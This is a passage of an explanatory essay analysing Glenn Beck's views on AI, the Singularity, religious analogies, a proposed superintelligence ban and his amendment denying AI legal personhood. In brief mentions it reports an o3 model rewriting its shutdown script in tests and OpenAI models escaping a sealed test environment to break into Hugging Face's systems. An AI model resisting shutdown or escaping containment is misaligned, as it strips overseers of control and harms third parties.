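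Beck does think someone could stop the developers. He told Stuckey that a source high up in the technology world expected governments to forbid ASI as it came closer. The source thought that if developers refused to comply, countries such as Russia and China might start killing them. Stuckey called the prospect terrifying. Beck's "never" therefore applies only to restraining a finished ASI, since people might still prevent anyone from finishing one.

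### Babel, the Watchers and unearned knowledge

On 4 October 2026, Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck spots a chilling pattern in AI* reported on a broadcast in which Beck traced the problem to Genesis and the Book of Enoch. He said that something being built now will give everyone abilities "that we have not earned" and that "we were not formed to carry".

In Genesis 11, people who all speak one language start to build a city, with a tower that reaches the heavens, to make a name for themselves. God sees that nothing they plan will be beyond them, so he confuses their language and scatters them across the earth. They can no longer understand one another, and the building stops. Beck had used the story before, in the 2025 broadcast about o3, when he called AI "the tower of Babel in reverse". In his version, machines do the building, and the work continues because they understand one another in languages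 that people cannot follow.

The Watchers come from the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish text by several authors, named after Noah's great-grandfather. EBSCO's *Book of Enoch* describes them as angels who defy God and father a race of giants, the Nephilim. One Watcher shows men how to make swords and shields, and others teach spells and astrology. The giants eat everything people can grow and then begin to eat the people, until God imprisons the Watchers and sends the Flood.

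Most Jews and Christians do not accept the book of Enoch as scripture. The Christian Post's *Why the book of Enoch is not Scripture* (2026) advises, "Read the book of Enoch. Just don't add it to your Bible." Beck had already discussed the book in November 2025 in The Glenn Beck Program's *The RETURN of a Hidden Biblical Alien Race?* (2025), where his guest Timothy Alberino connected Genesis and the giants to gene editing and transhumanism. Beck's own point about knowledge does not depend on the book being scripture, just as the story of Icarus can serve as a warning even though it is a myth.

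Only the Watchers' story is about unearned knowledge. The builders of Babel in Genesis bake their own bricks and are given nothing, although Blaze Media describes Babel as a shortcut in a subheading. AI partly resembles both stories. Its developers worked for what they know, like the builders, while its users get the results without the training, like the men who learned from the Watchers to make swords.

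Learning a skill slowly often teaches a person when not to use it. A chemist who spends years in a laboratory sees accidents, answers to supervisors and learns which mixtures kill people. Someone who gets a recipe from a chatbot in a minute skips that experience. Beck's example, as the article paraphrases it, was a teenager with a smartphone who can do things governments could not have imagined thirty years ago.

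However, people have not earned most of what they use. Patients who take antibiotics did not discover them, and Kurzweil's reading machine gave blind people an ability they had not developed themselves. An ability is therefore not wrong just because it is unearned. A narrower and more useful warning than the one in Enoch is that an ability is dangerous when it can hurt other people and those who have it lack the judgment to use it. Societies already respond to that danger with driving tests and medical licences.

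### Becoming more like God

Kurzweil would reject the comparison with Babel, since he sees technology as part of a spiritual process. He told PBS that beings move towards the godlike ideal "exponentially" but never reach it. This gives him some defence against a charge of idolatry, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite in every year, so an infinite God would stay infinitely far off. Most theologians would add that God is not the top of a scale of intelligence. Kurzweil was less careful in the documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009), where he answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists.

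Christian Brugger, a Catholic bioethicist who then taught at a seminary in Denver, stated the objection to Kurzweil more precisely than Beck has. He told Severson, in *Ethics of Human Enhancement*, that he objected to the philosophy behind Kurzweil's plans, the idea that people can overcome human limits and even death, and to treating technology as "a kind of savior". He did not object to technology itself, and was happy to let a robot do his vacuuming. He asked whether technology would overcome the prejudices "that cause us to hate our neighbor", and said religious people look to God for that.

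Kurzweil replied that people have always changed themselves and gone beyond their limits, and that in religious terms "that's what God intended us to do". This answers the objection that enhancement is unnatural, which Brugger had not raised. Kurzweil came nearer to Brugger's question when he predicted that computers would match people in emotional intelligence, in which he included "our whole moral system". But people already have that moral system and still hate their neighbours, so a machine that matched them would be a poor saviour. Brugger denied that computers could do this, because he does not believe the spirit can be reduced to electrical signals. His point about hatred holds even if he is wrong about that, since a drug that let people live for five hundred years would not make them any kinder.

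The doctrine of Beck's own church complicates the charge of pride. If people can become like God, as Latter-day Saints believe, the ambition cannot be sinful in itself, though the way they pursue it may be. In their founding affirmation, members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association call scientific knowledge and technological power "among the means ordained of God" for exaltation, the church's term for becoming like God. They expect these means to help bring about immortality and the resurrection. On this view, a person who cures ageing is doing God's work, much as a doctor is.

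The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints teaches that exaltation comes through Jesus Christ and through keeping covenants with God, and no machine can replace Christ or keep a person's covenants for them. A Latter-day Saint can therefore welcome longer lives and still call it idolatry to expect salvation from a computer. Beck belongs to the church, but that does not show where he stands on these questions.

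### Obeying the machine

Beck made his most persuasive version of the false-god argument in the February 2026 broadcast, and it hardly mentions God. He was discussing Moltbook, a site where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, posted messages to one another. Some wrote about freedom and autonomy, and many readers thought the machines were becoming conscious. Beck disagreed, saying that the agents had learned from human writing and would naturally sound as if they wanted what people want. He reminded listeners that people once believed "statues spoke for gods", and told them not to "mistake output for agency".

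Beck worried that people would start to treat AI systems as wise, then defer to them, and finally obey them. He expected that anyone who disagreed with an AI would one day hear, "Oh, really? AI is wrong, but you're right."

There is good evidence that people defer too easily to machines. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech filled a building with artificial smoke and had a robot guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched the same robot lose its way a few minutes earlier. Religious users face the same risk. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation's programme also discussed an AI priest that told people they could baptise babies in Gatorade. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) noted that people already entrust their physical and mental health to chatbots, and asked what would happen if some began treating AI as a god.

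People who cannot check a doctor's diagnosis are usually right to defer to it, and they will be right to defer to AI more often as it becomes more reliable. The complaint that machines have no wisdom is therefore stronger against today's systems than against the superintelligence Beck described to Stuckey. His warning about control applies more to superintelligence, because a system that makes foolish mistakes is easier to contain. However, a society that had got used to obeying weaker systems would find it hard to refuse a superintelligence.

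Beck included himself in the warning. Fifteen years earlier he had told his audience never to let a company scan their faces, but he now unlocked his phone with Face ID because he was "super tired of all the passwords". He said AI agents would win people over in the same way: "The real temptation won't be power. It will be relief."

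## From self-government to a ban on AI personhood

Beck first proposed self-restraint, which he later admitted he had lacked over Face ID. On 17 January 2013, he told viewers of his own television channel that machines would one day design things for themselves and that nobody could stop the trend. He compared technology to fire, which people have to master, and repeated the comparison that February. "The answer is not, should not and cannot be regulation," he said, according to TheBlaze, because any rule would be out of date by the time it passed. His alternative was to "tame ourselves". Press and Appearances' *What happens when machine overtakes man?* (2013) quotes a longer version of the remark, in which he said the answer was to be strong in "ethics, and community and decency".

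His example was the 3D-printed gun. Politicians were then proposing to ban high-capacity magazines, and one of his guests, Cody Wilson, said people had downloaded his group's design for a printable magazine more than 50,000 times in a week. A file that anyone can copy is very hard to ban. The most advanced AI is easier to police, at least while it is being built, because a developer needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a building that uses as much electricity as a town, and inspectors can find such a building.

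Self-restraint also works only on the people who practise it, so Beck's comparison with fire is a better argument for regulation than against it. A household that is careful with candles can still lose its home to a careless neighbour, which is why Parliament made Londoners rebuild in brick or stone after the Great Fire of 1666.

In May 2018 Beck discussed a new forecast from Kurzweil, that rich countries would adopt a universal basic income in the early 2030s and the rest of the world by the end of that decade. Such a scheme pays everyone regularly, whether or not they work. Beck's remarks quoted in TheBlaze's report were about how soon the Singularity might follow human-level AI. Kurzweil allowed about 15 years, but Beck said others thought "it could be 15 hours" and "we don't know". If 15 hours is possible, self-restraint is a poor plan, because a whole society can't learn new habits that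 quickly.

### From a warning to a prohibition

In July 2025, after xAI released Grok 4, Beck called 2025 "the last year that we have before things get really weird", according to Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025). He thought superintelligence might follow overnight once AI matched people at every intellectual task. His evidence was inconsistent, because he said Grok 4 had scored "100% on any test for any field", but the article also gives its score on ARC-AGI, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, as 16.2 percent. A model that excels in exams and does badly on new puzzles is impressive, but it is not close to doing everything a person can.

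The article is among the documents submitted for a US House hearing on 16 July 2025. Its inclusion does not mean that any member agreed with Beck's warning.

Three months later Beck asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, something he had called impossible in 2013. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) named him among the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, and he told his radio audience that he had signed it and urged them to do the same. The signatories want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. Because the ban would come before the invention, it answers his old objection that the law would lag behind.

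Tegmark, who was promoting the statement, gave Beck's listeners other reasons to think a ban could work. In *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, he pointed out that even a restaurant must pass a health inspection before it sells its first sandwich. He also said that nobody he knew in biotechnology wanted to abolish the Food and Drug Administration, and Beck answered, "Right." Beck had earlier worried in *Cowards* that the agency would block a cure for cancer found by a machine.

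Tegmark's main precedent was human cloning, which societies rejected even though it could have made people rich. When Beck recalled that somebody in China had done it anyway, Tegmark replied that the Chinese government had sent the man to jail. They seem to have meant He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of embryos, not cloned anyone. More importantly, twin girls had already been born when the authorities acted. A taboo in genetics may still succeed if one laboratory breaks it, but one violation would be enough to make a taboo on superintelligence fail if Beck is right that nobody could control the first superintelligence.

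A ban also needs an enforcer, most obviously the government, which Beck distrusts. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, including voting shares and board seats. Beck begged his audience not to let the government "get deeper in bed with these AI companies", according to Blaze Media's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan*. He can hold that view and still support a ban, because a government that profits from a company has a reason not to restrain it. But enforcing a ban would still require officials to inspect data centres and punish offenders.

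Sanders and Representative Greg Casar later announced a bill that would do this, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with a Cabinet-level regulator and the threat of 20 years in prison. Justin Haskins, who wrote the 2023 book *Dark Future* with Beck, opposed it in *Bern notice* (Haskins, 2026), objecting that it would put Washington "in charge of tomorrow". Haskins does not speak for Beck, but anyone who signed the statement and also distrusts Washington has to explain who else could enforce the prohibition.

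### The amendment

Beck's own proposal concerns what AI is in law. On 29 December 2025, Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025) printed a constitutional amendment that he had written, entitled "Prohibition on Artificial Personhood". Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law, which people have and corporations have in part. The amendment has four clauses:

1. No AI system, software agent or "other nonhuman intelligence" could be a person under the Constitution or under federal or state law, whatever its abilities.
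2. No such entity could have legal personhood, civil rights or constitutional protections. It could not sue or be sued, and it could not have the privileges of human beings or of "human-created legal persons such as corporations".
3. Congress and the states could both pass laws to enforce the amendment.
4. People could still use AI in commerce, science, education, defence and other lawful work, provided that the use gave the AI no rights or legal status.

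Beck predicted that AI companies would campaign for AI civil rights, because "if it has civil rights, no one can shut it down". He said an AI with civil rights could also vote.

Personhood alone would not give an AI the vote or protect it from being shut down. Corporations are legal persons, but they cannot vote, and their shareholders or a court can dissolve them. Children are persons in every sense and cannot vote either. An AI would need specific rights to vote and to keep running. Beck did say "civil rights", which may mean those rights, and his fear about voting would be justified if anyone granted them, because a company could copy one AI voter a million times before polling day.

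His fear about shutdown is only partly a legal matter. The o3 model that rewrote its shutdown script in Palisade's tests had no legal rights. The amendment would prevent a judge from ordering an engineer to leave an AI running for its own sake, but it would not ensure that the off switch works. It also would not help if the AI's owner refused to use the switch, because the owner's property rights would be unchanged.

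Existing law already supports Beck's position. No court has granted personhood to an AI, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025). Federal appeals courts have also ruled that an AI cannot be the inventor on a patent or the author of a copyrighted work. Beck could reasonably reply that he wants to settle the matter before companies have a product to defend. But the amendment would then guard against a future change and do little about what AI systems do now.

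### Companies, victims and implants

An AI might not need legal personhood if it could control a company, which is already a legal person. In 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a way to arrange this. Someone sets up a limited liability company whose operating agreement requires it to do whatever a particular program decides, then resigns, leaving the company with no members. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, all under the program's control. Bayern argued that some American statutes allow this. Other lawyers doubt that courts would tolerate it, and many statutes dissolve a company that has gone too long without members.

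Beck's amendment does not clearly prevent software from acting through a company. The company would be the legal person, and the amendment leaves companies alone. Its first clause mentions an "algorithmic entity", which a court might take to include a company run by software, but the amendment does not define the term. Requiring every company to have a human in charge would be simpler, and legislatures could do that without amending the Constitution.

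The ban on suing an AI probably helps the victims of careless developers. If an AI were a person, Kalantry argues, its makers could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the self-driving car, which owns nothing. Some scholars would require an AI to carry insurance, but Kalantry replies that its makers might buy too little and that nobody yet knows how much harm to insure against. If the AI cannot be a defendant, the pedestrian has to sue the people and companies behind it. California has made such suits easier to win with a law that forbids defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

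The case is harder when nobody can find an AI agent's owner. Admiralty law has long allowed a creditor to sue a ship itself, so a court can seize and sell it even if the owner is overseas. Lawmakers might one day want to allow similar lawsuits against an AI that holds money, but Beck's second clause would forbid them.

In its article, Blaze Media acknowledges that the amendment does not deal with the merging of people and machines, the subject that first drew Beck to Kurzweil. It describes Neuralink's brain implant as a two-way link between the brain and AI. Beck asked, "Are you now AI, or are you a person?" The description overstates what the first patients received, which was a device that reads signals from the brain so that a paralysed person can move a cursor.

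A patient with an implant today is clearly still a human being and therefore a person, and the device has no more standing than a pacemaker. The amendment's wording causes problems only for the hybrids that Kurzweil predicts, whose non-biological part would do most of the thinking, and for copies of a mind without a body. The copies would presumably count as "nonhuman intelligence" and have no rights. That fits Beck's belief that a downloaded person is only a record, but if he is wrong, denying them rights would be a terrible mistake.

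Shutting down a machine is also a different matter when it is inside someone. Around 2020, Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, leaving hundreds of people who had been blind with obsolete electronics in their eyes. They needed rights against the manufacturer, which the amendment does not address.

### Where others draw the line

Several states have acted without waiting for an amendment. In 2022, Idaho passed a law that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that also covers plants and the weather. North Dakota has a similar law, and legislators in Oklahoma and Ohio have proposed their own, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. The Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

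The sponsors give two kinds of reason. Tammy Nichols, an Idaho senator, told Kalantry that natural rights are "rooted in human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms", which is close to the argument Beck implied in 2013. In Ohio, the concern is that people could use AI to escape blame. Evans (2025), in *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*, summed up the bill as an attempt to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence. The second reason is easier to defend because it does not depend on a view of what a mind is or where rights come from.

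Kalantry agrees with the sponsors that AI should not be a person now, but finds the states' reasoning incoherent. Idaho's and Utah's legislators define a person as a genetic human being, then make an exception for corporations, which have no genes. Beck's amendment has a similar weakness because it protects "human-created legal persons", and humans also create AI. A rival amendment from Move to Amend (2025), a campaign against corporate power, avoids the problem because it would reserve constitutional rights for natural persons and deny them to corporations too. Beck's version would let an AI company claim constitutional protection for text its product generates.

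In March 2026, Minnesota legislators proposed a state constitutional amendment to deny AI free-speech rights. Critics quoted in *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) said it might silence people who use AI to write. Beck's fourth clause would probably address that objection because it protects lawful uses of AI.

The remaining disagreement is about what happens if AI changes. Kalantry uses legal scholar Jessica Berg's theory that something nonhuman can be a legal person if it has interests of its own, such as an interest in not suffering, or if its personhood benefits society, as a corporation's does. Kalantry thinks today's AI doesn't meet either condition, but a future system might. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues went further in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). They argued that conscious AI is a realistic possibility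 in the near future and that companies should start assessing their systems for consciousness. They did not claim that any existing system is conscious.

Beck's amendment would apply whatever an AI's abilities, so proof that a machine could suffer would not change its legal status. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would go further and declare in state law that AI systems are not sentient, though legislators cannot settle that question by voting. Cruelty laws protect dogs without making them persons, and a similar law for AI might be compatible with Beck's text because it would place duties on people.

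The best defence of a rigid rule is that companies will be able to build machines that, whether or not they feel anything, plead convincingly for their rights. Kurzweil predicted that such machines would persuade people. But an ordinary law would resist that pressure nearly as well, and legislators could repeal it if they turned out to be wrong. Repealing a constitutional amendment requires another amendment, which three quarters of the states must ratify.

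Beck signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which opposes legal personhood for AI and adds that nobody should design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". The second demand makes sense only if a machine could deserve personhood, so the declaration leaves that question slightly open.

### George AI and Franklin's fire

Beck makes heavy use of the freedom his fourth clause would protect. On 27 October 2025, five days after the superintelligence statement came out, he announced an online library called The Torch with a chatbot named George. Deseret News (2025) reported that it would draw on his collection of more than a million historical artefacts. He said on The Glenn Beck Program that by February 2026 he was spending between $150,000 and $250,000 a month developing his AI systems. He hoped George would eventually teach home-schooled children and answer them by name.

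Beck said his company watermarks the output of Glenn AI, a second system built from thirty years of his own words. He said he would never put it on his radio show, whose distributor does not allow AI, and he wanted its avatar to look artificial so that nobody would confuse it with him. He also warned listeners that George's answers are "not the founders".

His advertising has been less careful. Gizmodo's *Glenn Beck Is Giving American History the Grokipedia Treatment* quoted the claim that George offers "verified, factual, memorized, first source truth". The New Republic objected that somebody had to choose the sources, which include thousands of sermons because Beck believes most of the Declaration and the Bill of Rights came from the pulpit. Beck also says George has no information from after 1820, but it uses a large language model to put the founders' ideas into today's language, and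 a model can write in today's language only if it was trained on modern text.

Glenn AI gave Beck a good example of the gap between a person's words and his judgment. Beck spent the day before the February broadcast writing a monologue about Moltbook, and on the morning of the broadcast a colleague asked Glenn AI to write one too. Beck told his audience that the singularity was "still a ways away" and that Moltbook was probably a language game. Glenn AI had only Beck's old warnings to work from, and the colleague said it "went straight to the singularity".

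Ten days later Beck had George imagine how the founders would treat an invention that might put half of Americans out of work. The exchange appears in the machine transcript of StationLM's *MAGA Goes Off on Pam Bondi's Hearing. Glenn Has Some Thoughts* (2026). George had Washington ask for laws before the machine arrived, and Jefferson for education and limits on monopoly. In words Benjamin Franklin never wrote, it had him say that nobody would outlaw fire in Pennsylvania because the French had discovered it, but "never let heat go ungoverned". Asked which founder he agreed with, Beck chose Franklin, citing the line about ungoverned heat. In 2013 he had used fire to argue that people must govern themselves, but now he also wanted the technology governed.

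### "We are there"

On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that it would be wonderful. Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026), Beck agreed that "we are there" but did not share Altman's optimism. He said the word "singularity" comes from black holes and means that "you're past the point of return".

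He had the physics slightly wrong. The point of no return around a black hole is the event horizon, and the singularity lies inside it. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word in discussions of AI, used it in 1993 for a point beyond which our old ways of predicting the future stop working. People may still be able to change a future they can't predict.

Beck's use of the word "singularity" had shifted over the years. In the January 2013 programme it meant both that people and technology would become indistinguishable and that machines would overtake human intelligence. In 2018 he quoted Kurzweil's definition, which is about the speed of change. By December 2025, Blaze Media's account of his views used the word for an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to control, which *Cowards* had called the intelligence explosion. Merging with machines was now a choice people would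 face afterwards. In August 2026 the word meant only that nobody could turn back.

These events need different evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had failed to contain its models and that the models were capable hackers. It did not show that they could redesign themselves, and it had nothing to do with people merging with machines. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an expert similarly objected that the breach did not prove Altman's claim. Riemer and Peter (2026) rejected the claim outright in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. Only six months earlier, Beck had thought the singularity was some way off.

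The claim is also hard to reconcile with the statement Beck had signed. Tegmark had warned him on air that lobbyists for AI companies want people to believe the technology is unstoppable, just as an invading army wants its victims to think resistance is pointless. When Beck agreed that nobody could reverse the engines, he repeated the message Tegmark had told listeners to distrust.

Beck said the United States must first make sure that China does not control the outcome, or AI will become a tool of surveillance. This assumes somebody can still control the outcome. He said a town can refuse companies that want to build data centres, or it can "negotiate like hell" in public and demand an end to property taxes or payment of 20 percent of everybody's electricity bill. The demand is more realistic than it sounds, since data centres already pay a large share of the taxes in Loudoun County, Virginia.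 If enough towns refused, the companies would have fewer places to build, which would slow them down.
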